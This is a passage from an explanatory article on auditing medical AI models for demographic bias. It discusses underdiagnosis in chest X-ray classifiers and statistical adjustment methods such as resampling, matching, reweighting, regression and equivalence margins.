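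The "positive" result here is "no finding", so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. The study's underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients misclassified this way. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider underdiagnosis potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a patient with a wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor.

In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested the same kind of model on the Boston data with a slightly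 different threshold. It wrongly classified 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays as healthy, compared with 19% of White patients'.

In the groups where the model missed disease more often, it also called healthy people sick less often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so the model must be selectively calling people in these groups healthy. This describes the errors fairly but doesn't identify their cause. Any group with higher "no finding" scores overall will show this pattern at a shared threshold, and a younger group should have higher scores because young people are more often healthy.

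At the research hospital, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. That hospital admits people for illnesses its scientists are studying, and the test set included few patients over 80.

In their insurance results, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 or over, because those data were "highly confounded by patient age". But they did not adjust the racial comparisons for age, although Black patients in the Boston data were about five years younger than White patients.

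### Two replies and an answer

*Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, printed two critical replies in 2022. In one, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu argued that researchers must account for confounders before attributing a difference in performance to group membership.

In the other reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) distinguished three ways in which groups in a dataset can differ. Under population shift, they differ in characteristics such as age. Under prevalence shift, disease is more common in one group. Under annotation shift, the recorded diagnoses are wrong more often in one group.

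Age and prevalence are closely linked in these data. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, the share of X-rays labelled "no finding" was 7% for White women and 9% for Asian and Black women. Among women under 40, it was 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black women. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore expected a single threshold to produce unequal error rates even if the same features of an X-ray meant the same thing in every group.

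Annotation shift is harder to deal with. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 X-rays, of which 700 show disease and 300 don't. Radiologists report every X-ray in group A correctly but miss 100 of the diseased ones in group B, so group B's records list 400 healthy X-rays. A model that reads every image correctly will match the records on all 300 X-rays recorded as healthy in group A, but on only 300 of the 400 in group B. An auditor who trusts the records will conclude that the model recognises healthy people 100% of the time in group A and 75% in group B. A model that had learned to repeat the radiologists' mistakes would match every record in both groups and appear fair.

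This is why Bernhardt and colleagues say that a biased test set can make a fair model look unfair, or the reverse. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew their training and test images at random from the same datasets, so any systematic mistakes in the records would be in both. The argument casts doubt on their test but does not explain the gap they found. In the example, the accurate model seems to find too much disease in the group whose illnesses doctors overlook, whereas the real models found too little in the underserved groups.

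Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that the software's "no finding" labels in CheXpert agreed only moderately with radiologists' readings, with an F1 score as low as 0.76. They argued that this experiment could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data, but they did not claim that the models were fair.

The original authors then published a reply. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a short news article in *The Pathologist*, that they accepted several of the criticisms, including those about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to label the X-rays. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before anyone uses such models on patients.

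The first paper had already addressed part of the criticism. It argued that if a model misses more disease in Black patients because disease is less common among them, those patients are still at a disadvantage. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that explaining the gap makes it harmless, because a sick 25-year-old whom the model sends to the back of the queue is not helped by most 25-year-olds being well. But it does not rebut the testable claim that age produced much of the gap.

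### Resampling the X-rays

Glocker and colleagues ran such a test using resampling. They had 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients in CheXpert and 183,207 from 43,209 patients in MIMIC-CXR. About three-quarters of the images in each dataset came from White patients. In CheXpert, Black patients were 56 on average, compared with 61 for Asian and 64 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the averages were 61, 63 and 66.

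They trained a neural network on each dataset and set the threshold to give a 20% false positive rate over the whole test set. They then drew new test sets, with replacement, in which the three racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease prevalence. The table compares White and Black patients for two labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

| Dataset and label | Measure | Original: White | Original: Black | Resampled: White | Resampled: Black |
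|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | Sick patients called healthy | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | Sick patients called healthy | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Sensitivity | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | False positive rate | 21% | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | Sensitivity | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |
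| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | False positive rate | 22% | 15% | 22% | 16% |

The gap for "no finding" fell from 3 percentage points to zero in CheXpert and from 6 to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. Differences between the groups in the test set therefore seem to explain most of the racial gap in missed disease, as the critics had suspected.

For pleural effusion, the sensitivity gap stayed at 6 points in CheXpert and 5 in MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models are worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, because AUROC was 0.86 for both groups before resampling but 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients afterward, so the small gap appeared only after resampling. In MIMIC-CXR, AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients both before and after resampling. That model separated X-rays with and without effusions at least as well for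 Black patients, but it gave their X-rays lower scores, so it missed more effusions and raised fewer false alarms.

Resampling could correct only for the characteristics that Glocker and colleagues balanced. For example, small effusions are harder to see than large ones, so if Black patients' effusions were smaller on average, the model would miss more of them at every age. The recorded diagnoses could also be wrong more often in one group, and resampling would not correct them.

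The confidence intervals also need caution. In CheXpert, the interval for how often the model recognised healthy Black patients as healthy narrowed from 80–88% in the original test set to 80–82% in the resampled one. Only 312 X-rays of healthy Black patients were available in either case, so the extra precision cannot be real. The calculation probably treated copies of the same X-ray as separate images.

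Before resampling, the CheXpert model recognised 79% of healthy women and 79% of healthy men. Afterwards, it recognised 78% of healthy women and 82% of healthy men. This change is hard to judge because Glocker and colleagues balanced the racial groups, which does not guarantee that men and women will have the same ages. An auditor comparing men and women would need to draw another test set.

### Which correction did the work?

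Glocker and colleagues changed the racial balance, ages and prevalence all at once, but changing the prevalence alone could not have closed the gap at a fixed threshold.

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the ratio of sick to healthy patients. If the model misses 25 of 100 sick patients, copying every sick patient gives 50 misses among 200, so sensitivity stays at 75%. Any other change in prevalence also leaves both measures the same, provided the auditor chooses at random which sick patients and which healthy patients to copy or drop.

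However, the threshold may not stay fixed. After resampling, the false positive rates of the three equally sized racial groups averaged about 20% for both labels in both datasets, which suggests that Glocker and colleagues set a new threshold for each new test set. White patients supplied most of the images used to set the old threshold but only a third of those used to set the new one. Changing the prevalence within a group can also move a threshold set this way, because it changes how many of the patients used to set it come from that group. A threshold that maximises the F1 score also depends on the overall prevalence.

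A new threshold, however, moves every group's error rate in the same direction. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of sick patients whom the model classified as healthy rose from 19% to 20% for White patients and from 17% to 19% for Asian patients, but fell from 25% to 21% for Black patients. Balancing ages could move the rates in opposite directions, since it would make the White patients in the test set younger and the Black patients older. Age therefore probably accounts for most of the change.

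Age could plausibly contribute to the model's mistakes. Glocker and colleagues found that the network's outputs for younger patients tended to cluster with those for "no finding" cases. In training, a model can learn that a young-looking chest is usually healthy, which improves its predictions on average but makes it more likely to miss disease in a young person. Changing the prevalence of disease in the test set does not undo what the model learned from the prevalence in its training data.

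*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that the rate at which a newer model called sick women in the MIMIC data healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. With an age effect that large, even a modest age difference between racial groups could produce a noticeable gap in this rate between them.

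Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's patients, and the gaps hardly changed. In MIMIC-CXR, the model trained at Stanford also labelled 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick White patients as healthy, even though "no finding" was much rarer in its training data (9% against 31%). The researchers took this as a sign that the composition of the test set mattered more than the model. This is weaker evidence than the resampling, because Black patients were younger in both datasets and both models could have learned to associate youth with health.

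An auditor could measure the effect of age by balancing the ages while keeping the original threshold, then set a new threshold to measure how much that adds.

### When the gap survives

Some gaps remain after resampling. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the same method on a foundation model, a large network that its developers had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays for others to adapt to their own tasks. They built three classifiers on top of it and compared them with an ordinary network trained on CheXpert.

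Performance here means sensitivity plus specificity minus one. On resampled test sets, the three new classifiers did 6.8% to 7.8% worse for women than the average across all groups when identifying "no finding". For pleural effusion, they did 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients. The ordinary network had substantially smaller disparities. Differences in age cannot explain why the new classifiers had larger gaps, because all the models were tested on the same patients. Comparing models on the same test set can therefore reveal a fault even when some confounders were not recorded.

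Researchers still use resampling, sometimes with too much confidence. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) describes resampling the MIMIC-CXR test set so that demographic groups are equally represented while disease prevalence stays the same. The stated aim is for differences in AUROC to reflect the model's behaviour rather than skewed prevalence. But AUROC within a group does not depend on prevalence or group size. A difference in AUROC may still come from differences between the groups' patients, unless the resampling also gives the groups similar ages and disease severity.

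The hospital can be a confounder too. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from the same two hospitals. All 552 Hispanic patients and three-quarters of the 2,082 Black patients came from Boston, while three-quarters of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. The researchers compared races within each hospital because, if they had pooled the hospitals, a difference in equipment or record-keeping could have looked like a difference between races.

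None of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial gap in AUROC at either hospital. At a shared threshold, however, the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 percentage points, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6. The choice of threshold is therefore an obvious place to look for a remedy. When testing for significance, Lotfinia and colleagues also resampled patients, keeping each patient's images together, much as Simon and colleagues did with Sybil's scans.

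### Matching patients in an influenza model

Wolk, Lanyado and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Influenza Complications*, used matching to audit a model built from the medical records of 604,389 unvaccinated people in Pennsylvania. The model predicts who will catch influenza and then develop a complication such as pneumonia, so that the health system can encourage them to get vaccinated. Its AUROC was 0.79.

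They compared its sensitivity between groups and, where they found a gap, drew random samples in which the groups had the same ages. They also tested a simpler rule that flags everyone over 65. The sensitivity of that rule is the share of people with complications who are over 65, so it shows how much the groups differed in age.

| Groups compared | Cases over 65 | Crude sensitivity | Sensitivity after matching on age |
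|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black | 17% / 4% | 43.1% / 38.8% | 41.6% / 40.3% |
| White / Asian | 17% / 9% | 43.1% / 27.6% | 40.0% / 26.4% |
| Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 3% / 17% | 46.5% / 42.5% | 41.4% / 41.2% |
| Medicare / Medicaid | 71% / 3% | 52.0% / 49.5% | 54.1% / 59.2% |
| Medicaid / commercial insurance | 3% / 4% | 49.5% / 28.1% | 50.3% / 28.1% |
| Women / men | 17% / 15% | 45.0% / 39.7% | 45.8% / 40.1% |

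The gap between White and Black people was 4.3 percentage points before matching (p = 0.006) and 1.3 points after (p = 0.176). Wolk and colleagues concluded that age appears to account for the gap. This is a reasonable best guess, but the published intervals imply that the matched gap could be anywhere from about −1 to 3.5 points.

Even that range may be too narrow. The confidence interval for Black people's sensitivity narrowed from 7.0 points wide to 4.4 after matching, although matching normally discards people and so widens the interval. Either the matched samples counted some people more than once or they included people who were not in the first comparison. If the matched figures were only as precise as the original ones, the gap after matching could be from about −2 to 5 points, which means it could still be as large as the crude gap.

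Matching on age only slightly narrowed the gap in sensitivity between White and Asian people, from 15.5 to 13.6 percentage points (p = 0.014). The model flagged 23 of the 87 Asian people in the analysis (26.4%) and would have flagged about 35 at the White rate of 40.0%. Wolk and colleagues rightly advise caution about such a small group, but this is the racial gap that age does not explain, and it is worth checking in more patients.

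The results for Hispanic people show why matching on exact ages is better than a single split at 65. Like Black people, they had few older cases, yet their crude sensitivity was higher than the comparison group's. The risk of complications is high in both the very young and the very old, so a split at 65 would group infants with healthy 40-year-olds.

The insurance results are the hardest to interpret. Sensitivity was slightly higher for Medicare patients than for Medicaid patients before matching, and clearly lower afterwards. But the groups overlapped little in age, with 71% of the Medicare cases over 65, compared with 3% of the Medicaid cases. People under 65 generally qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure, and the few older people in the Medicaid group included some who had since moved to other insurance. The matched comparison is therefore between rather unusual members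 of both groups.

Matching women and men on age alone left a gap of 5.7 points in sensitivity. When Wolk and colleagues also matched on the number of visits over five years, sensitivity was 37.7% for both sexes. This is probably because people who see a doctor less often have less information in their records for the model to use. Although visits help to explain the gap, it is still a problem because the programme would miss a larger share of the men than of the women who go on to develop complications. Sensitivity was lower in the final matched sample than it had been for either sex before, so the sample probably contained unusually many people with few visits.

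Wolk and colleagues consider a gap explained if it disappears after matching on features that predict complications. But age and past visits are also inputs to the model, so matching on them could shrink a gap even if the scores were wrong, just as matching on nodule size could for PanCan2b. Comparing predicted with observed complications in young Black and young White people would be a useful further check.

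### Matching the training data instead

Matching can also help reveal what a model has learned. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict a patient's race from echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). One network distinguished White patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.59. White patients in the data were slightly more likely to be men, and sex is easy to recognise from these videos. When the researchers matched the training data on sex, the AUROC fell to 0.57.

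That is a small drop from a low starting point, but the opposite experiment had a much larger effect. When the researchers skewed the data until nearly all the White patients were men and nearly all the others were women, the AUROC rose to almost 0.84, about the same as for recognising sex. A network can therefore seem to recognise race when it is recognising another trait that differs between the groups.

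This explanation does not hold for every kind of image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, networks recognised race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients with similar BMI, while predicting race from BMI alone gave an AUROC of 0.55.

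## Reweighting and regression when several factors differ at once

Strata and matched pairs work well for one risk factor, but when several factors differ, an auditor has too few patients to fill the strata or form the pairs. Dividing age, pack-years and BMI into five bands each makes 125 cells. The 244 cancer scans from women in the lung screening audit would average about two per cell, and many cells would contain nobody from one sex. The auditor can instead keep every patient and either change how much each one counts (reweighting) or fit an equation that relates the model's errors to all the factors together (regression).

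### Giving one group the other's mix

Direct standardisation is the simplest form of reweighting. In the original worked example, an accurate model had a sensitivity of 85.5% in group A and 66.7% in group B only because group A had more high-risk people. To give group B the same mix of risk levels, the auditor divides the number of people in group A at each level by the number in group B at that level, and counts each person in group B at that level that many times.

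| Risk of cancer | A: people | B: people | Weight | B: weighted people | B: weighted cancers | Found by the accurate model | Found by a faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 500 | 0.4 | 200 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 300 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 117 | 100 | 70 |

The accurate model detects 100 of group B's 117 weighted cancers, so its sensitivity in group B rises from 66.7% to 85.5%. Its specificity falls from 83.0% to 54.7%, and both figures now match group A's.

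The last column shows the results if the model also uses scans but performs badly on them in group B, giving a low score to 30% of that group's high-risk people. It would find 28 of group B's 60 cancers, a sensitivity of 46.7%, and the crude gap would be 38.8 points. After weighting, it would find 70 of 117 cancers, or 59.8%, and the adjusted gap would be 25.6 points. Weighting removes the part of the gap that comes from the mix of patients, but the part caused by the fault remains.

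As with hypertension in the lung screening audit, the size of the remaining gap depends on which group's mix the auditor uses. Weighting group A to match group B instead gives a sensitivity of 66.7% in group A and 46.7% in group B, a gap of 20 points. The same fault causes a larger gap in a population with more high-risk people. The auditor should therefore choose the mix that most resembles the patients who will be screened, and name it beside the result.

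### Weights for a long list of factors

With many factors, the auditor estimates the probability that a person with a given age, smoking history and BMI belongs to each group. Logistic regression or a more flexible machine learning method can do this. In the example, 500 of the 700 high-risk people are in group A, so the probabilities are 5/7 for group A and 2/7 for group B. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.5, the same weight as before. The auditor does not have to sort patients into cells, because each estimate also uses data from patients with similar, but not identical, characteristics.

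After weighting, the auditor should check that the groups have similar distributions of age, pack-years and BMI, including at the extremes. Equal averages are not enough, because a group split evenly between 50-year-olds and 70-year-olds has the same average age as a group of 60-year-olds.

Reweighting can give a few patients very large weights. If only 10 of group B's 1,000 people were at high risk, each would need a weight of 50. About two of those 10 would have cancer, and those two would make up 85% of the weighted cancers. If the model missed one of them, group B's adjusted sensitivity would be 43% instead of 85%. The auditor can limit the largest weights, but then the groups no longer have quite the same mix. Reporting the largest weight and the effective number of patients lets readers judge how much the result depends on a few people.

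*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids extreme weights by reweighting both groups to a shared mix of characteristics, made up mainly of the kinds of people common in both. When the groups are the same size, a person's weight is the probability that someone with the same characteristics belongs to the other group. The weight therefore can't exceed 1, and it is close to 0 for someone whose characteristics are almost unknown in the other group.

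They developed the method to find out why a model performs worse in a new place. Their example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, which was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method divides such a drop into three parts, and the same calculation works for the faulty cancer model. Moving from group A's mix of cancers to the shared mix lowers sensitivity by 6.4 points. At the shared mix, sensitivity is 23.7 points lower in group B than in group A. Moving from the shared mix to group B's own mix accounts for the remaining 8.7 points.

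If most of the drop occurs at the shared mix, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting new data from the second population or looking for factors the model lacks. If the model does badly on kinds of people who were rare in its training data, the developer should recruit more of them. If the new population has more of the difficult cases already seen in training, giving those cases more weight during training may help. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two parts of the drop due to mix is somewhat arbitrary, so an auditor should not draw strong conclusions from the difference between 6.4 and 8.7.

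### What the comparison holds equal

Pfohl and colleagues adapted this idea to fairness audits. They compare each group with the whole population, weighted to resemble that group. If V is the factor to hold equal, each person in the population gets a weight proportional to P(A = a given V), the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to group a. The test statistic is:

T = performance in group a − weighted performance in the whole population

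For group B and the faulty model, the weights are 5/7, 1/2 and 2/7 at the three levels of risk. The weighted sensitivity of the whole population is 61.0%, so T is 46.7 − 61.0 = −14.3 points. With the accurate model, both figures are 66.7% and T is zero.

These weights can't exceed 1 either, but T can understate a gap. It is smaller than the 20-point difference between groups A and B at group B's mix because the whole population includes group B's own patients, for whom the model has the same fault. If group B supplied nearly all the data, T would be close to zero however badly the model performed for that group. T is therefore more useful for a minority group than for a majority, and an auditor who wants the size of a gap should also compare the two groups directly.

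V can be a set of risk factors, the outcome or the model's score, and each choice suits a different question. The table shows when the best possible model would have a T of zero. Under covariate shift, the groups have different risk factors, but people with the same risk factors have the same risk, as in groups A and B. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but presents the same way in both. Under outcome shift, the groups have the same risk factors but different risks, perhaps because of an unrecorded cause.

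| Held equal (V) | What the comparison tests | T is zero if the model does not use group | T is zero if the model uses group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Whether scores and outcomes depend on group among people with the same risk factors | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| Outcome | Whether sick people, and healthy people, have the same scores in each group | Label shift | None of the three |
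| Score | Whether people with the same score have the same actual risk in each group | Covariate shift | All three |

A good model can therefore have a nonzero T. If South Asian patients have a higher risk of diabetes than White patients of the same age and BMI, even the best model will have a gap after adjustment for age and BMI. If the model includes ethnicity, comparing patients with the same score is the fairer test, because people with a predicted risk of 10% should then get diabetes equally often in both groups.

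Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory with simulated data. For each of seven settings, they generated 70,000 people, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. The results generally matched the theory. For models that did not use group as an input, holding the risk factor equal removed the performance gap under covariate shift. It also removed the gap when the groups hardly overlapped, which is the false reassurance described earlier. Adding group as an input improved predictions in most of the other settings, although sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse.

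The simulations were a fairly easy test because they used a single risk factor, and in the outcome-shift setting that factor raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. Few real risk factors have effects that differ so sharply between groups, and a smaller difference would be harder to detect, particularly with a few hundred patients instead of 20,000.

Pfohl and colleagues also used census data from California, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. One model predicted whether a worker earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. Work, education, age and the other recorded factors explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics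 had different chances of being insured. Neither task is clinical, and nobody knows the causal graph for either. The results therefore show that the method runs on large real datasets, but not how well it would identify a fault in a cancer model.

A poor model can pass these comparisons too, a problem Pfohl and colleagues warn about. Suppose a model gives a score of 20% to the people whose true risk is 1%, and a score of 1% to those whose true risk is 20%. It would find 2 of 117 cancers in group A and 5 of 60 in group B. Weighting group B to match group A would give 2 of 117 in both, so the adjusted gap would be zero. Comparing people with the same score would not reveal the problem either, because those with a score of 20% have a true risk of 1% in both groups.

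*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) proposes comparing predicted with observed risk across many patient characteristics at once. It defines local miscalibration as a difference between the two among people with the same score and the same characteristics. Those characteristics do not have to be inputs to the model, so an auditor could look for errors by income or neighbourhood even if the model used only a scan.

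### Regression on the model's errors

Regression starts from the errors instead of the groups' characteristics. To adjust a gap in sensitivity, the auditor takes only the patients with the disease, records whether the model missed each one, and fits an equation such as:

log odds of a miss = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × age + b₃ × pack-years + b₄ × BMI

The odds are the probability of a miss divided by the probability of a detection. The coefficient b₁ describes how the odds differ between groups at the same age, pack-years and BMI. For specificity, the auditor fits a similar equation to false positives among people without the disease.

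Many studies stop there and report the coefficient as an odds ratio, which is a poor way to measure how much of a gap adjustment has removed. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 small tumours and 100 large ones. The model misses 50 small tumours and 10 large ones in group A, and 90 small tumours and 50 large ones in group B. Within each tumour size, the odds of a miss are nine times as high in group B as in group A. When the sizes are combined, the model misses 60 of 200 tumours in group A and 140 of 200 in group B, and the odds ratio is only 5.4.

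Tumour size cannot be a confounder here because both groups have the same mix of sizes. The difference in miss rates is 40 points for small tumours, for large tumours and overall. But adding size to the regression raises the odds ratio from 5.4 to 9, which an auditor might misread as evidence that size had been hiding part of the gap.

Statisticians call this property of odds ratios noncollapsibility. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an extreme example in which the odds ratio is 10 at every level of a risk factor but about 1.6 overall, even though treatment was assigned at random, with no confounding. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* reports that the distortion grows with the effects of both the group and the added factor, and disappears if either has no effect. Pearce (2026) notes in *Collapsibility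 in case-control studies* that ratios of probabilities do not have this problem.

To get an adjusted gap in percentage points, the auditor uses the regression equation to make two predictions of each patient's chance of being missed, one as if the patient were in group A and one as if in group B, leaving everything else unchanged. The auditor then averages each set of predictions, and the difference between the two averages is the adjusted gap. This method is called marginal standardisation. Like direct standardisation, it compares the groups at a single mix of risk factors, in this case that of all the patients with the disease.

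*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (Woo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used regression to audit a model that sorts small areas of a mammogram into normal and possibly abnormal. The test set had 13,390 areas from 5,404 patients. Breast density varies with race and age, so the regression of false positives included all three. Density was strongly associated with false positives, while race and age had no significant association after adjustment.

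In a separate regression of missed abnormalities, Woo and colleagues found that being White was associated with more misses (risk ratio 1.21), at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). Before adjustment, the model missed 8.2% of abnormal areas in White patients and 6.9% in Black patients, a gap of 1.3 percentage points.

Some of their other risk ratios are hard to reconcile with the crude results. The model missed 19% of areas with architectural distortion (a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue) but only 5–6% of those with a mass, asymmetry or calcification. The crude risk ratio for architectural distortion is therefore about three, but the reported one is 1.04. Adjustment could have lowered it, but a fall this large is more likely to come from how they converted odds ratios into risk ratios. They could have avoided the conversion by comparing the regression's average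 predicted probabilities with and without the feature.

The regression equation above assumes that each extra pack-year changes the log odds by the same amount, and that the odds ratio between groups is the same for everyone. The auditor can relax these assumptions by adding curves and interactions, but each addition needs more data. The neural network with the racial gap in lung screening missed 17 of the 28 cancer scans from Black participants, and these numbers are too small to support a detailed equation.

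The regression can also be uninformative. If a model uses only age, pack-years and BMI, two people with the same values get the same score, whatever their group. A regression that adjusts perfectly for those three factors must therefore show no gap between groups in missed cancers, even if the model greatly underestimates one group's risk. The regression is more informative for a model that uses scans or other information, such as the faulty model above.

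### Adjusting the ROC curve

Reweighting and regression of errors both require a threshold, but an auditor may want to compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a model's sensitivity and false positive rate at every threshold. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) introduced a version that compares sick people only with healthy people who have the same risk factors.

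For each person with the disease, the auditor calculates the percentage of comparable healthy people who have a lower score. For example, a 70-year-old with cancer might score higher than 80% of healthy 70-year-olds. The average of these percentages is the adjusted AUROC, the probability that a sick person scores higher than a healthy person of the same age. With several factors, a regression can estimate the scores of comparable healthy people, so the auditor does not need an exact match for everyone.

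Janes and Pepe applied the method to the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, using 429 men who developed the disease and 1,287 who did not. Older men have higher PSA levels and more prostate cancer, so part of the test's apparent accuracy on an ordinary ROC curve in the general population comes from age. After adjustment for age, the test detected 18% of cases when the false positive rate was 2.5% at every age, and 27% when it was 5%.

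Ignoring a factor can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose cancer is equally common at two hospitals, but one hospital's scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount. The model may rank patients well within each hospital, but when the hospitals are pooled, healthy patients from the first can score higher than sick patients from the second. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, show that pooling can raise or lower the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If one racial group attended both hospitals and the other attended only one, an auditor could mistake the effect of pooling for a difference in how well the model works for each group.

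The method works better for factors that distort a score than for factors that legitimately determine it. In groups A and B, the adjusted AUROC is 0.5, as it was within every stratum. The adjustment removes the gap between the groups, but it also excludes all the useful information in the model from the measure. For a scan-based model such as Sybil, the adjusted curve would show how much the scan adds to the information from age and smoking.

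When accuracy varies with age, the adjusted curve averages over the ages of the people with the disease, and those ages may still differ between the two groups being compared. An auditor must therefore also weight the people with the disease in both groups to the same ages. *ROCnReg* (2020) describes free software for calculating both an adjusted curve and separate curves at each value of a factor.

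Janes and colleagues caution that the adjusted area under the ROC curve has little clinical meaning, because doctors don't have to pick the sick person out of a pair. They prefer to report the share of cases detected at a fixed false positive rate. That share is calculated with a different threshold for each level of the risk factor, so it does not describe a programme that uses one threshold for everyone.

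### How small a gap is small enough

None of these methods will produce a gap of exactly zero in real data, and a gap that is not statistically significant could still be large. The auditor needs to decide in advance on the smallest gap that would matter, called the equivalence margin. If the gap's whole confidence interval lies within the margin, the data support treating the groups as equal for practical purposes. If the whole interval lies outside the margin, there is a meaningful gap. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

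*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points. In prior authorisation, an American insurer checks that a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay. Anterior's system uses large language models to read the patient's records and recommends approval or further human review. The company audited its own system on 7,166 cases, counting an error whenever the system disagreed with a nurse who reviewed the same case.

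Error rates differed between the 27 sets of medical guidelines in the data, and patients of different ages and sexes request different treatments. The auditors therefore used logistic regression and marginal standardisation to adjust the comparison of the sexes for guideline and age, and the other comparisons for guideline and sex.

| Comparison | Cases | Adjusted gap in error rate (points) | 95% confidence interval | Within 5 points? |
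|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6,505 | 0.51 | −0.64 to 1.57 | Yes |
| Aged 22–50 / 51 or over | 6,786 | 0.26 | −1.05 to 1.45 | Yes |
| Lower / higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | −0.39 | −2.79 to 2.69 | Yes |
| White / non-White | 920 | 0.28 | −4.72 to 5.50 | No |

The estimated racial gap is about as small as the others, but its interval extends past 5 points. Only 164 patients were recorded as non-White, and race was missing in 87% of cases. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. An auditor who looked only for statistical significance would have reported no racial gap.

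A 5-point margin is generous when the system's overall error rate is about 6%, because it would allow an error rate of 6% in one group and 11% in the other. The intervals for sex and age would also fit within a 2-point margin, which makes those results convincing, but the interval for socioeconomic status would not. To fit the interval for race within 2 points, the auditors would need roughly nine times as many cases, assuming the estimate and the proportion of non-White patients stayed the same.

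The single error rate is a larger weakness because it combines wrongly recommended approvals with unnecessary reviews, which can delay treatment. If the system wrongly recommended approval for 5% of one group's cases and unnecessary review for 1%, and these rates were reversed in another group, both groups would have an error rate of 6%. Separate margins for the two kinds of error would show the difference. A cancer audit likewise needs separate margins for sensitivity and specificity, based on the harm of a missed cancer and of an unnecessary scan.

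### Confidence intervals after adjustment

When calculating a bootstrap interval (one based on random resamples of the data), the auditor should again resample whole patients, not single scans or visits. In a study of hearing tests, Janes and colleagues resampled babies instead of ears because a baby's two ears tend to give similar results. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* also reports intervals from resampled patients. Selvaraj and colleagues resampled cases, so their intervals could be too narrow if some patients made several requests.

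The auditor should also re-estimate the weights or refit the regression in each resample. Pfohl and colleagues calculated the weights once and kept them fixed through 10,000 resamples, which leaves out the uncertainty in estimating them. This probably matters little with 20,000 people in the test set but could matter a great deal with 28 cancers.

Resampling cannot make up for missing patients. In the example with two high-risk cancers in group B, about one resample in eight would include neither of them, leaving no high-risk cancers in that group to weight. The auditor should therefore limit the comparison to lower-risk patients instead of reporting a very wide interval for everyone.

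### Choosing a method

Strata are still the best choice for one or two factors with plenty of cases, because readers can see every comparison and check the arithmetic. With more factors, weighting lets the auditor settle the weights before looking at the model's errors. Very large weights, or a shared mix that leaves out many patients, are also a sign that the groups are too different to compare well.

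Regression gives no such warning and, as in the Pune study, will produce an estimate even for a kind of patient that one group lacks. But it often gives a more precise answer when the groups overlap and the equation is roughly right. It is therefore a reasonable choice for moderately sized groups, provided the auditor has checked the overlap first and reports the gap in percentage points.

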